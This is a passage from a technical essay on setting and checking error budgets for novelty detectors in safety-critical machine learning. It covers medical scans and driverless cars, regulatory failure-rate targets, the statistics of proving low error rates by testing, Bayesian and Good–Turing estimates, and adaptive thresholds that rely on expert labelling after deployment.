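Doctors face this trade-off whenever they decide whether to investigate a possible illness. A missed case may be fatal, while an unnecessary work-up costs money, worries the patient and sometimes causes injury. Medical decision theory bases the choice on how many unnecessary work-ups would be as bad as one missed case.

Call that number *w*, and let *p* be the probability that the patient has the illness. Skipping the work-up has an expected cost of *pw*, and doing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The work-up is worthwhile when *pw* is larger, which means when

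$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

If a missed case is as bad as 99 unnecessary work-ups (*w* = 99), doctors should investigate any patient with more than a 1% chance of the illness. A hospital willing to handle 35 sepsis alerts for each real case implicitly treats *w* as at least 34. The detector in the base-rate example raises 526 false alarms for each real one, so responding to every alarm makes sense only if *w* is at least 526.

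The same weighing can compare thresholds, or show that a hospital should not rely on the detector. Suppose *w* is 50, so each miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, in the earlier hypothetical batch of 1,000 brain scans, 300 of them novel. With the original disease, the detector raised 35 false alarms and missed about 3 novel scans, for a weighted total of 35 + 3 × 50 = 185. Sending every scan to a radiologist would have given a total of 700, one false alarm for each known scan, so the detector was well worth having. With the disease that more closely resembled the known ones, the detector missed 222 novel scans, and the total rose to 11,135. Raising the threshold until it missed only 5% of novel scans would lower the total to about 1,270, which is still worse than sending every scan to the radiologist. No threshold does noticeably better than 700.

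The hospital can choose *w* before deployment, because *w* is a judgement about harm and doesn't depend on which scans arrive. It can't tell in advance whether the detector will do better than checking everything, but it still has a useful rule for reviewing the detector once real cases arrive.

Weighing the errors in this way is more flexible than a risk budget, since it accepts more misses when avoiding them would cause too many false alarms. This seems reasonable when the same patients bear both the risk of a missed illness and the burden of unnecessary tests. It is harder to defend on a road, where a smoother ride for passengers may mean more danger for a pedestrian who doesn't benefit. A fixed limit on the hazard rate gives the pedestrian some protection from this trade-off.

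### Numbers in safety standards

Several industries have written down such ceilings. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels. A function that operates continuously must have fewer than 10<sup>−5</sup> dangerous failures per hour at the lowest level and fewer than 10<sup>−8</sup> at the highest. For a function that the plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the chance of failure when needed must be below 10% at the lowest level and below 0.01% at the highest. A missed-novelty rate resembles this chance of failure when needed, for which the third level's ceiling is 0.1%.

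ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. For the most critical safety goals, such as preventing unintended full braking at speed, it suggests a target of fewer than 10<sup>−8</sup> violations per hour from random hardware failures.

For large aircraft, the FAA links the permitted probability of a failure to its effect:

| Class of failure | Effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
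| Major | Significant loss of safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10<sup>−5</sup> or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10<sup>−7</sup> or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10<sup>−9</sup> or less |

"About" is a loose term in the last two rows, because the FAA may accept a result up to three times the figure given. The FAA also describes the figures as guidelines, and a design that meets them may still fail to comply. For catastrophic failures, a calculation alone is generally not enough, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. An aircraft that depended entirely on one detector would therefore have difficulty complying even if its maker could demonstrate a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>.

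The figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> comes from dividing the target for all of an aircraft's systems together by 100. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives that target as less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. Engineers divided it by 100 because they assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. The training company Sassofia (2024) notes that the number 100 was arbitrary.

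The closest equivalent for driverless cars is a footnote in the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles. The 2022 text on EUR-Lex suggests an overall criterion of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation for bringing such vehicles to market. The European Commission (2026) amended the rules in March. For a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 20 hours a day, the 2022 criterion would mean about one death every 500 days.

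The car figure of 10<sup>−7</sup> is a hundred times higher than the aircraft figure of 10<sup>−9</sup>, mostly because it covers everything an automated driving system might do wrong, while the aircraft figure covers only one type of failure. The overall figures for cars and aircraft are similar, although an aircraft accident usually kills more people.

A car developer who wanted to divide the 10<sup>−7</sup> as aircraft engineers do would need a list of the ways the car can fail. No such list exists for novel inputs, since each new kind of object could be a separate entry. The developer can still set aside one share of the total for all novel inputs. A tenth would give 10<sup>−8</sup>, the budget in the first example, but the regulation doesn't specify what the share should be.

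The footnote doesn't bind manufacturers either. They define their own acceptance criteria, but must take account of accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art where such information is available. According to guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, they may count injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts instead of deaths. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this freedom when the rules were in draft. It wanted public authorities to set the acceptable level of safety, because otherwise companies would decide how safe their own vehicles have to be.

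### Worn-out parts and learned perception

A hardware target such as 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour covers random hardware failures, which happen when a part wears out or breaks, and it may not suit the network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers can run thousands of identical parts, count the failures and expect a similar rate in the next batch, as long as conditions such as temperature and vibration stay within the tested range. Parts also fail independently, so if each of two computers has a probability of 10<sup>−5</sup> of failing during an hour, both will fail in the same hour with a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup>.

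A trained network fails when it receives an input it handles badly, not because it wears out. A second copy fails on the same inputs, so two copies miss as many novelties as one. The hourly failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur, so it can change overnight even if the network stays the same.

The Joint Research Centre's guidance accordingly separates hardware failures from failures that occur when a system works as built but its specification was incomplete or its sensors cannot cope with the conditions. It describes methods for assessing hardware failures as well established. For the second kind, it suggests using simulation and road data, and it recommends combining the resulting numbers with qualitative arguments because the numbers are limited in scope.

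One of those methods splits the target between components. If a camera detector and a radar detector must both miss an object before the car is in danger, and their errors are independent, each may miss 3.2% of novelties and the pair will miss 0.1%. This result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the radar misses half of the objects that the camera misses, the pair misses 1.6%, or 16 times the limit.

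Aviation has long had a similar difficulty with ordinary software, which doesn't wear out either. The FAA's guidance says engineers may be unable to test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a disciplined process of stating requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process is stricter when an error would have worse consequences. Development assurance works less well for a learned component, because developers often use machine learning when they can't write complete requirements.

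Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe the problem for networks that find the runway in camera images during landing. They list how to translate a system's safety requirements into criteria for its learned parts as an unresolved question. They also stress that novelty is only a rough proxy for error, because a network may handle a novel image correctly and fail on a familiar one. A developer who has met the budget for missed novelties therefore still needs to set aside part of the total error budget for mistakes on familiar inputs.

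The FAA exempted failures of emergency exits and emergency lighting from its probability targets and required particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. This equipment matters only in an evacuation, and evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for calculating failure rates. The exemption is a useful precedent for novelty detectors, but an imperfect one because a driverless car relies on its perception every second, while an aircraft rarely needs its emergency exits.

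### As safe as a careful driver

Most recent laws on driverless cars use a human driver as the standard instead of a numerical error rate. The United Nations body that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation No. 185. According to UN News (2026), an automated car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must show that it poses no unreasonable risk.

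Britain has adopted a similar test. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. In the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposed requiring the vehicles only to match those drivers' safety. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final principles will go to Parliament in 2027.

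A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering its own test for automated lane-keeping, defines such a driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British government found no agreed definition and chose to use observable behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as them.

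The main argument for a human benchmark is that people will keep driving if automated cars stay off the road. A regulator who insists on 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per hour when human drivers cause 10<sup>−7</sup> would ban a car that halves deaths. Supporters also think that the public understands the comparison, and that the benchmark adjusts to the setting, since a careful driver faces different risks in a village than on a motorway.

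An absolute target is useful because engineers can divide it among components and put it into the risk formula. A designer can't work out from "as safe as a careful driver" how many novelties a detector may miss. An absolute target also stays just as strict in countries where people drive badly.

The British government considered a numerical target for self-driving cars, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. Small early deployments would not produce enough data to show whether a car met the target. Safety also varies between types of road, collision records are incomplete, and the results would arrive only after the car had been authorised. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could check the number in advance. Most of them apply equally to a claim that the car is as safe as a careful driver, but the government can test a car's behaviour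 before authorising it, at least in the situations its testers think of.

The European figure of 10<sup>−7</sup> is itself a human benchmark, because the Commission derived it from accident data on existing buses, lorries and cars. The Joint Research Centre acknowledges that the figure does not reflect how well careful drivers perform. A standard based on careful drivers should therefore be stricter, though no one has published an agreed number for such drivers.

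Some people want a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39% opposed it, several of them because they wanted a more ambitious one. In the more recent round, critics argued that the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Manufacturers replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way. The government also feared that going beyond the UN regulation would delay cars that might save lives.

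Comparing an open-world system with a person by overall death rate can hide how badly the system handles unfamiliar situations. In an invented example, careful drivers cause 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per hour, of which only 10<sup>−9</sup> come from failing to make sense of something unfamiliar. An automated car eliminates drunk and drowsy driving, which helps reduce deaths from all the other causes to a total of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. The car could then cause 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per hour by failing to make sense of unfamiliar things, 40 times the human figure, and still match the careful driver overall.

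The total number of deaths would be no higher, which is a reason to accept this, but different people would die, and they might well be those who look unusual to the detector. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) warned in its response to the British government that comparisons of overall figures can mask important differences. Under the draft principles, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which partly addresses this concern. To apply that principle to novel inputs, a regulator would need to know how often careful drivers fail to cope with something they have never seen, and ordinary accident statistics are unlikely to record this.

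## Can testing show that the error rate is low enough?

The most direct way to check an error rate is to run the system for a long time and count the dangerous events. Suppose they occur independently at a true rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when λ*n* = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. If *n* hours pass without an event, then,

$$\text{95\% upper limit on the rate} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

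Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run that long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The rule works for trips or scans as well as for hours. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's operator had completed her route 73 times with the system driving. For 73 trips without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/73, or about 4% per trip.

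For the budget of 10<sup>−8</sup> harmful events per hour from the previous section, *n* has to be 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need about 34 years. A single event during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours, or 54 years. The test would also fail many cars that meet the budget. A car with half the permitted rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours without an event.

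A developer can shorten the test by measuring only one factor in the hazard rate, the detector's miss rate. The detector in that example can be allowed to miss at most 0.1% of dangerous novelties, so it would have to catch 3,000 in a row. At one novelty per 1,000 hours, the same fleet would encounter 3,000 in about four months. This test works only if somebody notices every novelty the detector misses and the developer already knows that only 1% of misses cause harm.

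The 3,000 novelties must also resemble the ones that come later. When Song and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector, it had low miss rates on three collections of images but a 76.5% miss rate on a fourth. Testing it on more images from the first three wouldn't have revealed this.

### Centuries of test driving

Butler and Finelli (1993), both of NASA, made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> during a 10-hour flight, which means an average time to failure of about 10<sup>10</sup> hours. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and few projects can afford to test more than ten copies.

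They also examined a possible shortcut, in which programmers repeatedly find and fix bugs, then extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because the remaining bugs hardly ever cause a failure.

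Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and process them quickly. If a system gets one input a day and testers can check one every tenth of a second, they can establish the same reliability in 1.3 years. Software that reads brain scans is closer to this case than a car is. But the test would need about 400 million inputs, and a hospital does not have that many scans with known diagnoses.

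Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a long period without failures. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system and sees $t_0$ hours of perfect operation, they derive

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. An observer must therefore see 10<sup>9</sup> hours of safe operation to have even odds of another 10<sup>9</sup> hours.

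A record of good engineering doesn't close this gap. If a development method has produced a reliable enough system in all *n* projects so far, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes in ten projects, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the resemblance.

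In *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the arithmetic to automated cars. Their benchmark was American drivers' 2013 record of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the distance needed for 95% confidence and the time 100 cars would take to cover it, driving around the clock at 25 mph.

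| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the benchmark | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

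The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement if it is real.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove through test driving that self-driving cars are safe before launch, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. Crash rates are easier to measure, but a car that has very few ordinary collisions could still fail disastrously in a rare, unfamiliar situation.

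Commercial fleets are now larger than the 100 cars in that calculation. Waymo's cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024 across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to figures the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) took from the company's reports. At that pace, the 275 million miles in the first row would take seven years, or less if the fleet grows. The much stricter 10<sup>−8</sup> budget would take 7.5 billion miles at 25 mph, or about 190 years at the 2024 pace. A commercial fleet would also carry passengers for years before it had collected such evidence.

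### Prior evidence

All these calculations leave out what engineers know about a system before it goes on the road. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior belief about the failure rate, which the assessor updates as test results arrive. But when testing produces few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, try to reduce this danger with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor only needs to supply a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below 10<sup>−9</sup>", because a complete probability distribution would probably contain assumptions that nobody can justify. The method then finds the distribution that fits this statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

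Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let *p* be the rate that the assessor wants to establish. If *n* hours pass without a failure, the least favourable distribution puts the favourable belief at exactly ε and the rest just above *p*. The confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

(Zhao and colleagues count in miles, but the reasoning is the same.) With *p* = 10<sup>−8</sup> and ε = 10<sup>−9</sup>, reaching 95% confidence takes the following amounts of driving:

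| Prior confidence in a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> or less | Failure-free hours | Time for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 65 years |
| 50% | 3.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 37 years |
| 90% | 8.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 9.5 years |
| 95% | 0 | None |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the claim needs slightly more driving than the rule of three requires. (The two kinds of confidence differ, since the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true.) Prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed only when it nearly establishes the claim by itself. Littlewood and Strigini had likewise concluded that someone who wants to claim a median of 10<sup>6</sup> hours to failure after only 10<sup>3</sup> hours of testing must more or less believe the claim before testing starts.

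Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only stops the car, could provide strong prior confidence. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods and look up how often similar subsystems, verified in the same way, later proved faulty. A novelty detector has no comparable record. The miss rates measured in earlier sections ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the images, so it is hard to see what would justify starting with 90% confidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, also warns that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often prove wrong.

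The method also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. A developer who retrains the network every month therefore never accumulates decades of evidence about one system. Zhao and colleagues partly defend the method by arguing that a reliable safety subsystem may keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned components change.

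Even the count of failures can be uncertain. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can let a car proceed or intervene. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been pointless. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulator. Many logs also record that a failure occurred without recording whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who use such logs can make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to be cautious.

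Bayesian arguments are more useful for claims about the near future. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has run for 10<sup>7</sup> hours without an event has about a 1% chance of one in the next 10<sup>5</sup> hours. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and others to expand a fleet in stages on this basis, so that each stage carries little risk and adds evidence for the next. The risk per hour may still be well above 10<sup>−8</sup>, but the company limits how many hours people are exposed to it.

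### Simulation and chosen scenarios

A simulator can run faster than real time on many computers at once. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance it had driven on roads.

Testers can gain even more by choosing what to simulate. Most hours on the road contain nothing difficult, so scenario-based testing skips them and stages the difficult moments. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus once in 10,000 hours. If the car handles 30,000 simulated versions without a crash, the rule of three limits its failure rate in this scenario to 10<sup>−4</sup>. Multiplied by the frequency of the scenario, that gives 10<sup>−8</sup> crashes per hour, from 30,000 short runs instead of 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours of driving. (This one scenario would use up the whole budget. If 100 such scenarios shared it equally, each would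 need 3 million runs, which is still feasible on computers.)

The calculation needs a reliable figure for how often the scenario occurs in real traffic, since a tenfold error there changes the result tenfold. It also needs simulated pedestrians that are as hard for the network to recognise as real ones. If they are easier, all 30,000 runs share the same flaw, and running more doesn't help. The testers also need a reliable way to judge whether each run succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests possible. Doubts about the test equipment and the judgement of results then become the main limit on what a test can show.

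The hardest assumption to defend for an open-world system is that the list of scenarios is complete. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled. Testing 100 scenarios puts an upper bound on the risk from those 100, but the risk from everything else could be larger than their combined risk.

### Counting the kinds seen once

Developers can estimate how much is missing from such a list by looking at how often each kind of situation has turned up so far. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters and people have sorted them into kinds, such as "cyclist at a junction" or "loose dog". Thirty of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, says that the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is about

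$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{encounters}} = \frac{30}{10{,}000} = 0.3\%.$$

This is because, if we remove one of the 10,000 encounters at random, its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind occurred exactly once, which is true of 30 encounters. So 0.3% of the encounters would each have surprised someone who had seen all the others. If the next encounter comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance of surprising the developers. With only 30 such kinds, random variation could easily shift the figure by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

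This estimate doesn't require a list of the unseen kinds. It can also show that more driving isn't helping. If the fleet continues to 100,000 encounters and 300 kinds have then appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is still 0.3%.

But the estimate depends on how finely people sort the encounters. If they record "animal" instead of "dog", "deer" and "escaped horse", fewer kinds will appear only once and the estimate will fall, even though the road is no safer. The estimate also doesn't show whether an unseen kind is dangerous or whether the detector would miss it.

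This reasoning fails when the distribution changes, because the next encounter is no longer like one removed at random from the log. Suppose the company collected all 10,000 encounters in a desert city and then moves to a snowy one, where 5% of encounters involve something that never occurs in the desert. The chance of meeting an unseen kind rises to about 5.3%, nearly 18 times the estimate. The desert log would be the same whether or not the company moved, so no analysis of that log could have predicted the rise.

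### A separate estimate for each situation

Developers who expect conditions to vary can at least keep the evidence from each condition separate. CUBICS, a method that Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, makes a separate estimate for each situation and updates it as results arrive from tests or use. Developers can gather this evidence by running a component in "shadow mode", where it operates on a vehicle without controlling anything.

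For each situation, the method counts *r* successes and *s* failures and divides belief into three parts:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Uncertainty starts at 1 with no data and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The estimated success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. If the car can't determine which situation it is in, CUBICS splits the evidence between the possible situations. For example, if there was an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure occurred, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry count.

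Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles of a component in eight situations, using failure rates they had chosen. The estimates approached the true rates but remained more uncertain for the rarer situations. Herd and colleagues then tested a YOLOv12 object detector, which locates people and vehicles in images, on photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, and counted how many of the people it found.

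| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure barely reflects the poor result in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in those conditions. Herd and colleagues got the same average of 65.3% when they combined the separate estimates, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as when they pooled all the data.

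In fog, the detector found 5 of 22 people. An ordinary 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the 65% on clear days. These numbers don't support the paper's description of the foggy case as one where performance looks adequate but the data are thin. People in the same photograph are not independent tests, so the true interval may be wider, but the sensible response is still to keep the detector out of fog until it improves.

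When a sample is very small, the estimate stays close to its starting assumption. The test photographs included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a success rate of 33% for this case with an uncertainty of 0.67, so an engineer can see that the estimate is unreliable.

Sorting the evidence this way requires much more of it. To show that the miss rate is at most 0.1% in each of eight situations, the rule of three requires 3,000 clean results per situation, or 24,000 in total. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce about a million situations, which would require about 3 billion clean results. Testers also need to know the right answer in every case. The photographs came with labels, but a car in shadow mode has no label for a pedestrian it failed to detect.

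CUBICS never discounts old evidence, so its estimate responds slowly to a change within a situation. Suppose a component has succeeded in 9,900 of 10,000 trials, and then a fault cuts its true success rate to 50%. After 1,000 more trials, the estimate is still about 94.5%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that the overall figure assumes the list of situations is complete. An unlisted situation gets no weight in the average.

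### Old evidence in new conditions

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. A mechanical engineer can test a beam under twice its expected load and conclude that it will hold the expected load. For software, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no measure of stress for comparing environments. Novel inputs to a trained network pose the same difficulty, since nobody can say whether snow is twice as severe a test as rain.

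Past safe operation therefore supports a claim about changed conditions only when combined with a claim about how much they changed. If no set of circumstances becomes more than *B* times as frequent as before, the limit on the hazard rate becomes *B* × 3/*n*. A developer who wants to promise 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour despite a tenfold shift needs 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> clean hours, which would take the fleet of 1,000 about 340 years. No value of *B* covers circumstances that never occurred in the old conditions.

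Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a vehicle that moves to a new environment, provided that the assessor can state some prior belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. If the assessor has good reason to think that the new roads are easier, for example because they have less traffic and lower speed limits, the old miles still count as evidence. Confidence in the car's safety is then limited by confidence in that belief. Littlewood and Strigini recommend cautiously supposing that the system fails whenever such an assumption is false. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new roads are no harder could then never be more than 90% sure that the car is safe on them, however many miles it had driven on the old ones.

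The assumption is easy to make without noticing. Waymo's confirmation checks worked in small power cuts, but that was not evidence that they would work in the San Francisco blackout.

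## Can the error rate be kept under control after deployment?

Once a system is in use, its developers can see which inputs it receives. If experts can identify which of those inputs were novel, the developers can measure the detector's errors on real traffic and adjust the threshold. The proofs that rule out a guarantee before deployment don't cover this case, because they assume that nobody has labelled any novel inputs. Whether developers can control the error rate in practice depends mostly on how many labels the experts can supply and how soon.

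### A threshold that starts strict

Vishwakarma and colleagues propose a method that begins with the threshold so high that the detector flags everything. Experts therefore read every brain scan at first, and the system relaxes only as their labels accumulate. For each new input:

1. The detector computes a score and compares it with the current threshold λ.
2. If the detector flags the input, an expert labels it as known or novel. If the detector accepts it, an expert still labels it with a small probability *p*, such as 20%. This is a random audit.
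3. The system uses all the labels so far to estimate the missed-novelty rate at every candidate threshold, and adds a margin ψ for sampling error.
4. The system moves to the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is no higher than a target α, such as 5%. If no threshold qualifies, it goes on flagging everything.

Here, α is a target error rate, not the share of novel inputs. The method uses the lowest safe threshold to send as few known inputs as possible to the experts.

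The audits are necessary because flagged inputs only reveal the novelties that the detector caught. Each novelty that turns up in an audit also stands for others that nobody checked, so it gets a weight of 1/*p*, while a novelty that the detector flagged gets a weight of 1. The estimate at threshold λ is

$$\widehat{M}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{total weight of the labelled novelties that score above } \lambda}{\text{total weight of all the labelled novelties}}.$$

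Suppose the threshold has stayed put for a while, and the experts have found 480 novelties among the flagged scans and 4 in audits of a fifth of the accepted ones. Those 4 represent about 20, so the estimated missed-novelty rate is 20/500, or 4%. (This form of the estimator comes from Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, a follow-up to the original method. The original divides by the number of novel inputs instead of their total weight.)

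An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow for the margin. The system recalculates the estimate after every input and then picks whichever threshold looks best, so over thousands of recalculations it would sooner or later pick one that looked safe by luck. Vishwakarma and colleagues derive a margin that holds at all times and all candidate thresholds together, with probability 1 − δ:

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\ln\ln\!\left(\frac{3cN}{2}\right) + \ln\!\left(\frac{2L}{\delta}\right)\right]}, \qquad c = 1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{p^2}.$$

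Here *N* is the number of novel inputs so far, *L* is the number of candidate thresholds, and β is the share of the novel inputs that came from audits.

This margin shrinks slowly. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 20%, it takes roughly 17,000 novel inputs to bring ψ down to 5%, and until then the experts have to label everything. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered the proven constants too pessimistic and used smaller ones in their experiments. They tuned these on simulated coin tosses so that the interval was wrong less than 5% of the time on average, a weaker condition than being right at every moment. With the smaller constants and simulated scores, the experts could stop labelling everything after 1,770 inputs when 20% of inputs were novel, and after 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include about 354 novel inputs, so if one input in 1,000 were novel, the experts would have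 to label about 354,000 inputs before the detector saved them any work.

In these experiments, the method kept the missed-novelty rate below 5% while the distribution of novel inputs stayed the same. A fixed threshold chosen from known inputs produced a rate far above 5%. These results are good evidence that the method works, but not that the theorem's guarantee held, because the theorem requires the larger margin.

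The method also assumes that the experts are always right. If a novelty looks so much like a known disease that the detector misses it, a radiologist may well miss it too. If the experts in the example had recognised only half the novelties in their audits, the true count would be 8 instead of 4, and the missed-novelty rate would be 7.7%.

### When a new kind of novelty arrives

The guarantee holds only if the distributions stay the same. But as with a fixed threshold, background shift alone doesn't raise the missed-novelty rate. When Vishwakarma and colleagues lowered the scores of the known inputs halfway through a simulation, the experts had more work, but the detector missed no more novelties than before.

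A new disease is more serious. In another simulation, the scores of novel inputs followed a bell curve with mean −6 and standard deviation 4, and the mean rose to −5 after 50,000 inputs. A threshold that let through exactly 5% of novel inputs before the change would let through about 8% afterward. This change was mild. If the mean had risen to 0, the same threshold would have let through 44%.

Labels from before the shift now keep the estimated error rate from rising quickly. About 10,000 of the first 50,000 inputs were novel, so after another 1,000 novelties from the new distribution, the estimate at the old threshold would have risen only from 5% to 5.3%. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore let the system use only its most recent novelties, such as the last 5,000. A shorter window detects the change sooner, but its margin can never get very small, so the detector always flags more known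 inputs than it needs to.

The system decides that the novel inputs have changed when

$$\widehat{M}(\lambda) - \psi > \alpha,$$

that is, when even the low end of the interval is above the target. A cautious operator can then empty the window and reset the threshold to its maximum. The detector stops missing novelties at once, because it flags everything, and the experts have to label every input until the evidence builds up again. A hospital would need enough radiologists for this at the very time when a new disease was arriving, and the blackout in San Francisco showed how quickly a surge of requests can overwhelm reviewers.

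No theorem limits how many novelties get through between the change and the alarm. If the new kind scores above the threshold, only the audits can reveal it. On average, an expert sees the first such case after five have arrived if 20% of cases are audited, and after 100 if 1% are.

Yamada and colleagues also retrain the scoring rule on the novelties that experts found. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a fixed mix of novel images, the retrained detector raised the share of known images it accepted by over 40% compared with moving the threshold alone, while the missed-novelty rate stayed below 5%. When the novel images changed from scenery to objects that were harder to tell from the known ones, the retrained detector at first missed more of them than the one with a fixed scoring rule, because it had specialised in the old novelties, but it recovered quickly. When the new images were easier to recognise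 than the old ones, the missed-novelty rate never exceeded the target. The proof covers a more cautious variant than the one tested, and again only while nothing changes.

### Controlling the average

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does not assume that the distribution is stable, and it guarantees only the long-run average error rate. Conformal methods set thresholds by ranking the scores of past labelled examples. The adaptive version raises or lowers the error level used to set the threshold after each new label. A version that adjusts the threshold directly is easier to follow.

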